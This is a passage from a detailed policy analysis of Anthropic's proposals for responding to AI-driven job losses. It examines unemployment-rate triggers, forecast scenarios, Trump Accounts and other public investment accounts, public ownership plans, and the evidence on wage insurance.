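The alternatives have their own faults. Participation falls as the population ages, so retirements alone would eventually trigger a fixed threshold. Employment among people aged 25 to 54 avoids most of that problem but misses the recent graduates whom AI seems to have affected first. Job growth responds quickly, but the early estimates are unreliable. The Bureau first reported 29,000 new jobs for September 2026, raised that to 60,000 a month later and now puts the figure at 3,000. The Bureau doesn't revise the unemployment rate from month to month in this way.

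The unemployment rate is also easier to defend politically. A trigger that releases billions of dollars will attract opponents, who would find it harder to attack a percentage reported in the news every month for decades than an index of five signals whose weights somebody had to choose. It seems reasonable to let unemployment start income support automatically and to use the other signals to force an early review. Anthropic's proposed monitoring unit could conduct that review, but someone would first have to decide what level of each signal requires one.

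The Sahm rule is an example of a complete trigger. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it in 2019 to start payments to households automatically at the beginning of a recession. The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the past year. A rise of half a percentage point signals a recession.

Unemployment averaged 4.1% from September to November 2026. No earlier three-month average in the past year was lower, so the reading is zero. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Dec. 2* (2026) also gave a reading of zero, just before the November figures came out. The rule would be triggered once the average reached 4.6%. That would take about 850,000 more unemployed people, compared with the 10 million needed for Tier 2.

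The Sahm rule measures change in unemployment, so it works even when unemployment starts low. It also specifies the averaging period and the baseline, which Anthropic leaves out. But it can't replace the tiers, because it cannot distinguish a mild recession from a catastrophe. It also gave what looks like a false alarm in 2024, and it would miss a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year, it would go from 4% to 10% in 15 years without ever triggering the rule. A better design for AI would use a rule about change to start preparations and fixed unemployment levels to determine how much support to pay.

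### Which tier the forecasts point to

When Anthropic wrote the framework, it had little evidence about which tier was likely. It cited a modest forecast, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and one with collapsing wages, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. It did not match either forecast to a tier.

Three months later, Anthropic's economists published a model that can do so. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects the US economy to the start of 2030 under scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. It assigns no probabilities to them.

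The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks that people perform many times. Reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. For each scenario, the economists choose the share of tasks that AI can do in 2030 and the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it. Multiplying the two gives the share of work done with AI. In the extreme scenario, this is 50% × 60%, or 30%. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives 1.4%.

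The scenarios also rest on assumptions about how much more productive AI makes this work, how much of it AI does alone, and how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI takes over. These assumptions are multiplied together, so moderate differences in them produce very different results. The net share of tasks that passes from people to machines is 1% in the modest scenario, about 7% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one.

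Only "cognitive" occupations are directly exposed to AI, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. When AI reduces demand for this work, some people have to move to other jobs, such as construction or nursing assistance. This leads to unemployment for two reasons. Pay in cognitive jobs falls only gradually, so firms lay off people they would have kept at a lower wage. These people then struggle to change fields, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. Unemployment rises by the number of workers who leave cognitive occupations minus the number other occupations absorb.

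| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | **3.8%** | **3.9%** | **4.6%** | **11.9%** |
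| Tier | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 or 3, depending on the peak |

In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's own model, unemployment is clearly above 10%. It exceeds the peaks of 1982 and 2009 but not those of 2020 or 1933, so the scenario cannot be assigned to a tier until Anthropic specifies which peak to use. Korinek and colleagues compare it with annual averages, which reached just under 10% after the financial crisis and about 8% in the pandemic. By that standard, the scenario would be in Tier 3.

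The trigger works less well in the substantial scenario. The economy grows faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half, but the overall rate ends up at 4.6%, almost exactly where it was in November 2025. The US could therefore go through a larger economic change than the internet brought without ever leaving Tier 1. Most Americans seem to expect a change of about this size. When the economists surveyed 10,980 adults about AI's progress and ran their answers through the model, the median result was also 4.6% unemployment.

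How quickly pay adjusts matters even more. No agreed estimate exists, so Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive wages close half the gap to the level that would clear the market. They then rerun the extreme scenario with other speeds, keeping the assumptions about AI the same.

| Part of the wage gap that closes each year | Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | Unemployment, all workers |
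|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Half | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 15.2% |

If wages hardly move, AI pushes unemployment above every past peak except the Depression's. If wages are fully flexible, the same technology leaves unemployment lower than it is today, but office workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. A government watching only the main trigger would then remain in Tier 1 while middle-class pay collapsed. This result, from Anthropic's own research, is the strongest reason to give wages their own threshold.

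The unemployment figures could be wrong in either direction, but two omissions from the model make unemployment look too low. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the model calculates output from the supply side, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, and other businesses then cut jobs too. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which could close off the manual jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

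On the other hand, every displaced worker in the model keeps looking for a job. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that much of the adjustment has historically come from people entering and leaving the labor force. If many stopped looking, the official unemployment rate would be lower than the model's for the same loss of work. This is the Windfall Trust's objection, which the model cannot be used to test.

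Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, lists the criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understates what is visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Reviewers also noted that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs them. For example, a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician in the model immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

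The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so for now the unemployment rate is nearly useless for telling them apart. The model's inputs may be more informative. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities grow, how quickly it spreads and how much it raises productivity, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signals. Governments could use the reporting duties that Anthropic proposes to track the share of work done with AI. If they saw that share climb rapidly from 1.4%, they would have time to prepare Tier 2 before people started losing their jobs.

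## Giving people a stake in AI's profits

The framework's main proposal for sharing the gains is an investment account for every American. Anthropic wants the government to start providing these accounts now, while unemployment is low, without waiting for a trigger. If labor's share of income fell, people who live mainly on wages would still receive some of the profits.

### The accounts that already exist

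Anthropic would build on Trump Accounts, which Congress created in July 2025 and which opened for deposits on 4 July 2026. Each is legally an individual retirement account (IRA), the standard American account for private retirement saving, with special rules that apply until the year the child turns 18. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) sets out those rules.

The Treasury pays $1,000 into the account of any US citizen born from 2025 through 2028, once a parent or guardian asks for it. Family, friends and employers can add a combined $5,000 a year, of which at most $2,500 can come from an employer. Charities and state governments can exceed that limit if they give the same amount to every child in a broad group, such as all children born in a given year. The technology executive Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion under this rule. According to the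 Senate Republican Leader (2026), this provides $250 each for 25 million children aged ten and under in areas where the median income is below $150,000.

The money must go into a fund that tracks the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American shares, with annual fees of no more than 0.1%. The law rules out individual shares, bonds and single-industry funds. Families generally cannot withdraw anything before the year the child turns 18. After that, the holder pays income tax on the investment gains and on the government's $1,000, plus a 10% penalty on most withdrawals before age 59½. Exceptions to the penalty include higher education, up to $10,000 for a first home, up to $1,000 a year for emergencies, and health insurance premiums during unemployment.

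On 1 October the Treasury opened 60 million Trump Accounts, in addition to about 10 million that families had already set up. In June it had not planned to open any on its own initiative, because it feared breaking privacy law. Every American under 18 with a Social Security number now has an account, Greene (2026) reports in *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*. But a parent still has to claim the account through an app before the child can receive the $1,000, according to *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026). Parents claimed fewer than 1% of the new accounts in the first week, Paudel (2026) points out in *60 million children got Trump Accounts*.

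The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) describes the accounts as one of the fastest-growing wealth-building programs in American history. About 27 million accounts hold the $9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). That is an average of about $330 each, and more than 40 million other accounts are empty. Only 1.7 million children have received the government's $1,000, which is roughly a quarter of those eligible, based on a Wall Street Journal estimate in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) gave a higher share of 39% in June, but that figure seems to cover only children born in one year.

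About $1.7 billion of the total is federal seed money, and friends and family have added just over $1 billion. Most of the rest probably came from the Dells' gift. Charity has therefore reached far more children than the government's larger payment, which parents have to request.

InvestmentNews also saw a gap in sign-ups opening between richer and poorer families. The Treasury secretary said that 86% of participants come from families earning less than $200,000 (Gore, 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). This is not very reassuring, because a similar share of all American households earn less than that.

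### What Anthropic would change

| | Trump Accounts in December 2026 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Children under 18 | Also young adults starting work and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually all working-age adults |
| Government seed money | $1,000 for children born 2025–28 | Permanent accounts; no amount given |
| Withdrawals | None before the year the child turns 18, then IRA rules | Also for retraining, relocation, credentials and other costs of changing jobs |
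| Investments | Broad US index funds | Also shares in AI companies |

Including young adults among the first recipients fits the payroll evidence, which suggests that AI affected them first. Choosing workers by occupation is harder. The government would need an official measure of AI exposure, and people would have a reason to lobby over it or time a job change around it. Programmers, whose work Claude covers most, would qualify before cooks and bartenders, who usually earn less and may have no savings. Paying everyone at once would avoid these problems but cost more.

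Adults can already use the money for higher education without a penalty, though they pay income tax on it, so Anthropic's change to withdrawals is smaller than it looks. It would add moving costs and probably short courses that do not count as higher education. Every early withdrawal gives up later growth. A 25-year-old who spends the money on a certificate will not have it at 45, when a second career change may be harder.

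### How much an account would be worth

Anthropic wants to start before disruption is visible because the accounts need time to grow. Suppose the government deposits $1,000 and the investment earns 5% a year after inflation:

After 18 years: $1,000 × 1.05¹⁸ ≈ $2,400

After 5 years: $1,000 × 1.05⁵ ≈ $1,280

A typical full-time employee in the US earns roughly $63,000 a year, so the account would replace about two weeks' pay after 18 years and one week's pay after five. Income tax at 12% would reduce the five-year balance of $1,280 to about $1,120, and the early withdrawal penalty could reduce it slightly further. The government would have to deposit about $26,000 eighteen years in advance, or $49,000 five years in advance, to replace a full year's pay.

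President Trump has said that children with the accounts will be "quite rich" by age 18, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). That could be true of children whose families contribute the maximum of $5,000 a year, which would grow to about $140,000 at the same 5%. A child with only the seed money would have $2,400, so without larger public deposits for poorer children, the accounts could widen the gap they are supposed to narrow.

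Anthropic concedes that the accounts are "slow-compounding", do not cushion job losses in the near term, and need to be combined with the income support in Tiers 2 and 3. Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs covers one to five years, so the relevant growth is what an account could earn in five years. Even at an exceptional return of 20% a year, $1,000 would grow to only about $2,500 in that time. The size of the deposit matters far more than the starting date, and Anthropic does not propose a size.

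The cost depends on it too. These are rough estimates for a single deposit:

| Who receives it | People | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–24 | 31 million | $31 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| The most exposed quarter of workers | 41 million | $41 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| Everyone aged 18–64 | 210 million | $210 billion | $5.3 trillion |

A $25,000 deposit would be worth about half a year's pay after five years, but giving one to every working-age adult would cost about three-quarters of what the federal government spends in a year. The $1,000 version is affordable but would do little for someone who has lost a job.

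The government would also probably have to borrow the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the public contributions to Trump Accounts raise the national debt by the same amount as they raise the children's savings. In effect, taxpayers borrow to buy shares and give them away. If the government pays 2% interest after inflation and the shares return 5%, the country gains, but it bears the loss if they return less than 2%.

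Accounts could still work as insurance if AI made profits soar while wages fell, because share prices would then probably rise when people needed the money. But the accounts would fail as insurance in an ordinary recession. The S&P 500 lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009, while unemployment climbed toward 10%. Also, if investors already expect large profits from AI, today's share prices reflect those profits, so new owners will earn exceptional returns only if profits are even larger than investors expect.

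Accounts would have to be very large to make up for a big shift from wages to profits. If the labor share fell by ten percentage points, about $3.2 trillion a year would move from workers to owners at today's level of output, or about $15,000 per working-age adult. A person would need roughly $300,000 in shares, earning 5% a year, to replace that income. Accounts of that size for every working-age adult would hold about $63 trillion, which is comparable to the value of the US stock market.

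### What earlier accounts achieved

The best experiment on accounts for children is SEED for Oklahoma Kids, which began in 2007. Researchers recruited the families of about 2,700 newborns and gave a randomly chosen half a college savings account with $1,000 in it. The accounts opened automatically, and almost nobody refused one. When the children were about four, mothers in the account group reported somewhat better social and emotional development in their children, mainly in poorer families, and fewer symptoms of depression in themselves. The families could not yet spend the money, so these effects probably came from higher hopes for the child's future. Most families saved nothing of their own in the program. The children only reached 18 in 2025, so it is too early to know much about how the money affects them as adults.

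Automatic enrollment makes a large difference to how many children a program reaches. Maine's Alfond Grant, a $500 college grant for newborns, reached only about 40% of children when parents had to apply. The program later switched to enrolling every baby. But automatic accounts can still go unclaimed. The United Kingdom gave children born between September 2002 and January 2011 a Child Trust Fund, usually with £250 from the government, and opened the account itself if parents did not. In 2024, over 670,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which held an average of about £2,200. Trump Accounts now have a similar problem, and parents who never claim the account also miss the seed money.

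Baby bonds are larger public deposits that go mostly or entirely to poorer children. Connecticut invests $3,200 for each baby born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The state expects this to grow to between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when the person claims it, from age 18 to 30. They can put the money toward education, a home or business in Connecticut, or retirement savings.

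Nobody has followed a generation that received baby bonds into adulthood, so estimates of their effects come from simulations. Naomi Zewde (2020), in *Universal Baby Bonds Reduce Black-White Wealth Inequality*, modeled deposits ranging from $200 for the wealthiest families to $50,000 for the poorest. The median white young adult in the data had about 16 times as much wealth as the median Black young adult, and baby bonds would have reduced that ratio to 1.4. This result assumes that the investments perform as expected and that families do not save less in response.

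All of this evidence concerns children, who don't need the money for years and don't have jobs to lose, so it is very weak evidence on whether an account would help a 45-year-old accountant change careers. It does suggest that the government should open accounts and deposit money without requiring people to sign up, and give more to people who have less, but Anthropic's phased plan mentions neither.

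### Shares in AI companies

The existing accounts can already hold a stake in some AI companies, although Anthropic says they can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". An S&P 500 fund owns Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are among its largest holdings. It doesn't include private developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but both announced in 2026 that they were moving toward a stock market listing, as Huamani reports. Once they list and enter an index, the accounts will own a small part of them without any change in the law.

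Going further would mean putting a larger share of the money into AI companies than a broad market index does. The argument for doing so is that their shares might rise most in the future that hurts workers most. But a technology can transform the economy while its early investors lose money. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. The same could happen with AI if competition from cheap or free models kept profits low. Workers would then lose their jobs while their AI shares lost value, and most of the gains would go to the businesses and consumers who use AI. A broad index would capture some of those gains because it also includes companies that save money by using AI.

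Somebody also has to provide the shares. When the government buys them at the market price, the public gains only if they later do well. Windfall Trust mentions an analysis by the Harvard economist Karen Dynan and colleagues that recommends such purchases as one of several policies that make sense in any AI scenario. If companies instead issue new shares, either as a donation or to pay a tax, their existing owners bear the cost because their stakes shrink.

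A donation might also be modest per person. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at $850 billion, and Fortune put Anthropic at $965 billion in June. Five percent of both would be worth about $91 billion, or $430 for each working-age adult. An AI company could also fund children's accounts under existing rules by giving shares to a charity, which could sell them and pay the cash equally into the accounts. Anthropic's proposed change matters mainly if the accounts are to keep the shares.

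Anthropic also leaves open whether the AI shares should carry votes. An index fund's managers normally vote on behalf of its investors. If a government trustee voted the AI shares, politicians could influence decisions about products, hiring or safety. Non-voting shares would prevent that, but the public would then have no say in companies whose decisions could put people out of work.

### Public funds and Alaska's dividend

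For Tier 3, Anthropic lists three forms of ownership: much larger capital accounts, sovereign wealth funds and shares for workers. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. Unlike an individual account, it covers people who are born or arrive later, and nobody can spend their whole share in a bad year. The drawback is that politicians decide what to do with the returns.

Alaska has run such a fund since 1976. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 the fund has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in overall employment,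 though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, about $110,000 for each of Alaska's 740,000 residents, but the dividend that year was only $1,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought about three times as much then. A 2018 rule lets the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, or close to $4 billion. In 2025, less than a fifth of that went to dividends, and most of the rest paid for public services. The governor halved the dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could decide its size.

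The same temptation would arise with a national fund, especially if AI reduced revenue from taxes on wages. The fund would need about $6.8 trillion to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% withdrawal, and those payments would leave nothing for services. Matching Alaska's fund per person would take about $37 trillion.

Alaska also had an easier start because the state owned the oil. Private shareholders own the AI companies, so a national fund would have to buy a stake, acquire one through a tax, or accept one that is offered. Alaska also invested its income from one risky industry in a range of assets outside it. An AI fund on that model would collect money from AI companies and invest most of it in other things, which is almost the opposite of holding AI shares.

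### Shares for workers

Anthropic's other Tier 3 idea is to give workers "partial ownership in AI enterprises". If this means the companies that develop AI, it would reach few of the people at risk, because call center agents and paralegals work elsewhere. It could reach millions if it means any business that uses AI. Many American companies already have employee stock ownership plans, in which a trust holds shares for employees and pays them for their vested shares when they leave.

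Such a plan would compensate people for automation only if they kept their shares after losing their jobs. A worker who was laid off before the profits arrived and had to cash out at once would get little. People who were never hired would get nothing. Owning shares in one's employer is also risky, since workers can lose their wages and savings together. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its shares made up about 60% of its employees' main retirement plan.

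### Rival plans for public ownership

Anthropic published its framework during a wider argument about who should own AI. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan notes that no legal mechanism existed for taking them in AI developers. On 10 June, the day the framework came out, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that he was still promoting the idea later that month.

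OpenAI was more receptive than Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public wealth fund made up of AI companies' shares. Tech Times reported that OpenAI would donate shares to such a fund and that Anthropic was "sitting it out". By July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

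Sanders wanted ten times as much. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which he estimates would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that it thought would hurt Americans. Everyone in the US would receive about $1,000 a year from an initial 5% payout (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

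| Plan | Public stake | How the public would get it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading AI company | Donation by the companies | No transfer of shares appears to have followed |
| Sanders | 50% of the largest AI companies | One-time tax on their stock | Not law |
| Trump | Not specified | Talks with the companies | No agreement appears to have followed |
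| Anthropic | Not specified | AI shares in capital accounts; a sovereign fund only as a Tier 3 option | Not adopted |

The payouts would differ enormously. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 5% of their shares and the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, every American would receive about $13 a year. Sanders's plan would produce a meaningful sum, but half of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been worth only about $0.9 trillion in June, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from much larger companies. Many of these are in the S&P 500, so the tax would also take half of the shares that pension funds and Trump Accounts hold in them.

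The promised payments would also use up the whole 5%. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders also wants the fund to help pay for housing and other public needs. Covering those too would require smaller payments, a payout above 5% or very fast growth. Many AI companies pay shareholders little or nothing in cash, so the fund might have to sell shares every year to meet its commitments.

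Any large public stake would give the government a conflict of interest, because it would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this problem even for OpenAI's smaller version. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that public ownership would also give the government a reason never to let the companies fail. A fund limited to non-voting shares, with managers independent of the regulator, would reduce the conflict of interest. It would do less about the pressure to rescue failing companies, since voters who get a yearly check from AI companies will want those companies to survive.

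## Insuring workers against lower wages

Wage insurance is meant for someone who loses a job next year and finds another that pays a quarter less. An investment account does little for that person. With wage insurance, the government makes up part of the difference between the old pay and the new for a limited time. Unlike unemployment insurance (UI), it pays people only once they are back in work, which gives them a reason to take a job sooner, even a worse one.

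Anthropic wants the payments to be temporary, capped and government-funded. It does not say what share of the lost pay they should cover, how high the cap should be, how long the payments should last or whether to set an age limit. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei describes a more generous version, in which the government pays people "the difference between their new and old salaries". He mentions no cap or time limit.

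### How the payment works

The US ran a small version of wage insurance as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It began as a pilot in 2002, became permanent in 2009 and ended with the rest of TAA in 2022. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) describe its rules in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. The Labor Department first had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs at a workplace. Workers aged 50 or over who then took a lower-paid job could receive half of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. The two years began when they started the new job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first, so any time spent searching after benefits ran out counted toward the limit.

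The new job also could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Between 2009 and 2011 the limits were slightly higher, at $12,000 in payments and $55,000 in salary.

Suppose a worker falls from $80,000 to $60,000. The gap is $20,000 a year, and half of it is $10,000:

| Design | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap, no cap | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Half the gap, $10,000 total cap | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
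| The whole gap, if paid for two years | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Former US rules | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The former program would have paid this worker nothing, because $60,000 is above its earnings ceiling. If Congress had raised the ceiling with inflation, it would be roughly $75,000 today and the worker would qualify. A fixed ceiling can also reward people for taking a lower salary. Someone who used to earn $80,000 would have made more over two years in a $50,000 job, with $10,000 in total payments, than in a $54,000 job with none. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for salaries just under the ceiling, but the workers they studied had earned only about $45,000 on average, so few would have faced that choice.

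The cap would matter much more for white-collar workers. About 85% of recipients in the US program never reached it, but the worker in the example reaches it after a year.

Paying the whole gap, as Amodei describes, would leave the worker with no financial reason to look for a better-paid job or ask for a raise, because they would end up with $80,000 whether the new job paid $60,000 or $40,000. Employers could offer less, knowing that the government would make up the rest. With half-replacement, the worker still keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar earned.

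### Three tests of the idea

Anthropic cites evidence from three countries, and only the American results are clearly good.

| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | People aged 50 or over who lost jobs to trade | People who permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous work | Unemployed people aged 50 or over with at least 180 days of benefits left |
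| Share of the gap | Half | 75% | Half, after tax |
| Duration | Up to two years | Up to two years from the offer | As long as the unemployment benefits would have lasted |
| Main hurdle | New pay of $50,000 or less | A full-time job within 26 weeks | Applying before starting the job |
| Effect on employment | 8–17 percentage points higher over two years | 4.4 points higher for full-time work within six months | None detected |

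Hyman and colleagues used the age limit as a natural experiment. People laid off just after their 50th birthday should resemble people laid off just before it, except that only the older group could get wage insurance right away. The researchers linked TAA records to Census Bureau earnings data for 28,000 workers whose layoffs the Labor Department had certified between 2009 and 2013.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To allow for this, the researchers added a comparison group of 48,500 workers from firms whose TAA applications had failed, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Two years after the layoffs, employment in the certified group was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. In the comparison group, it was 7.7 points lower. The difference between the two results,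 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance on employment.

Nearly half of that estimate therefore comes from the drop among people who were never in the program. The estimate is right only if both groups respond to disability benefits in the same way. The researchers could check this at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Employment in the certified group fell at 55 by about as much as it had in the other group at 50, which gives that assumption some support.

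Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,300 (27%) more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments. About two-thirds of this came from spending more time employed. They found jobs about three months sooner, and those jobs did not pay detectably less. This is surprising because wage insurance makes low pay more acceptable. The researchers' explanation is that job offers get worse the longer someone is unemployed, so returning to work quickly made up for being less choosy.

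The American data don't support Amodei's hope that wage insurance will encourage people to start on a new career ladder. Most of the workers changed industry, but those with wage insurance were no more likely to do so than those without it. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more years to benefit from a new career.

The Canadian test was a randomized experiment. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reported the results, and *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010), by the head of the organization that ran the test, later summarized them. In 1995–96, researchers enrolled 8,144 people in five cities and offered a random half of them a supplement worth up to C$250 a week. Only two in ten ever received a payment. The offer brought some people back to full-time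 work sooner, but it cut time on unemployment benefits by just 0.2 weeks. After 15 months, the group with the offer was earning 4.6% less than the other group, perhaps because a few people had accepted worse jobs.

Germany introduced its scheme in 2003. *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“* (Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues, 2006) compared people aged 50 and 51, who qualified, with people aged 48 and 49, who did not. It measured how many of those who lost a job in March were working again by November, in the year before the scheme began and the year after. The chances of finding work fell in both groups as the economy weakened, and the gap between the groups hardly changed. But people started only about 4,700 subsidized jobs in 2003 and 6,400 in 2004, around 1% of all new jobs in the eligible age group. With so few users, even a large benefit for each would barely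 have changed the averages.

### Why the results differ

The 26-week deadline probably explains much of the Canadian result. Six in ten people offered the supplement did not find a full-time job in time, so they could not collect it. The American pilot had the same deadline until 2009, and few people received payments from it either. In the later US study, more than 30% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks.

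Hyman and colleagues also point to the Canadian study's small sample. That is less convincing, because a study that randomly assigned more than 8,000 people should have detected an effect even roughly as large as the American one.

In Germany, employment office staff rarely mentioned the scheme. Those who dealt with employers preferred subsidies that went to the employer, and those who advised jobseekers reserved it for people undecided about a low-paid offer, who almost never came to them. People usually found a job themselves before applying, and some offices then rejected their applications as late. The rules also required the new job to pay the union rate where one existed, which excluded many jobs in eastern Germany. The government later made the scheme more attractive because so few people had used it, according to Bernhard, Brussig and colleagues (2007), in *Entgeltsicherung*.

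Better publicity might not have raised take-up much. Hyman and colleagues describe a later German experiment in which sending people information about the scheme made more of them aware of it but increased take-up only slightly. Awareness was also incomplete in the US, where 53% of eligible workers in one survey knew about the American scheme. The main US results come from the half of certified layoffs where the researchers expected take-up to be highest. The four-year earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they applied that filter.

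Age and the type of job loss may also matter. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that older people who lose their jobs are more likely to leave the labor force for good, partly because they expect any new job to pay much less. A supplement may therefore change more decisions at 50 than at 35. Most of the American workers had lost their jobs in mass layoffs, many at firms that were closing, and they had been with their employer for about seven years. Losses like these lead to large pay cuts, and therefore to large payments. Brussig and colleagues also found signs that the incentive was stronger for people facing bigger pay cuts.

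The US comparison group was unusual too. Workers under 50 could get extended unemployment benefits, but only if they attended training, which may have kept some of them out of work for longer. The study therefore measures the effect of wage insurance as an alternative to that package, not as an addition to ordinary unemployment benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same team, used data from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-run effects.

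### Whether it pays for itself

Anthropic writes that in the US, avoided unemployment insurance payments and higher income tax revenue fund the measure, which fairly summarizes what Hyman and colleagues calculated. They estimated that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, slightly more than half from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from income tax. They put the cost at about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration. The payments are low because many eligible people didn't know about the program.

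The benefit savings would probably be smaller elsewhere, because people in TAA could draw unemployment benefits for much longer than the usual 26 weeks. Workers just under 50 were out of work for almost 18 months on average, and getting someone back to work in month 15 instead of month 18 saves nothing if their benefits ended in month six. But even without any benefit savings, a program like the old one would bring in close to $5,000 in extra tax if it had the same effect on employment. That would still cover the cost, though by a much smaller margin.

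It is harder to sustain for better-paid workers. Take the person who falls from $80,000 to $60,000. Using the study's figures for benefits and tax rates, each quarter of a year that this person returns to work sooner is worth:

$5,031 in benefits + 19.3% of $15,000 in pay ≈ $7,900

The government would recover a $10,000 payment if wage insurance got the worker back to work about 16 weeks sooner, which is close to the average effect in the study. Without the cap, the payment would be $20,000 and the worker would have to return 33 weeks sooner. The subsidy grows with the pay gap, but unemployment benefits have a maximum, so the savings don't rise as fast. People who find equally well-paid jobs would receive no subsidy, which would lower the average cost. But the government would save nothing by subsidizing workers who would have taken the lower-paid job just as quickly anyway.

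Another possible problem is that if Congress funded wage insurance, the states would keep much of the savings, because they pay for ordinary unemployment benefits.

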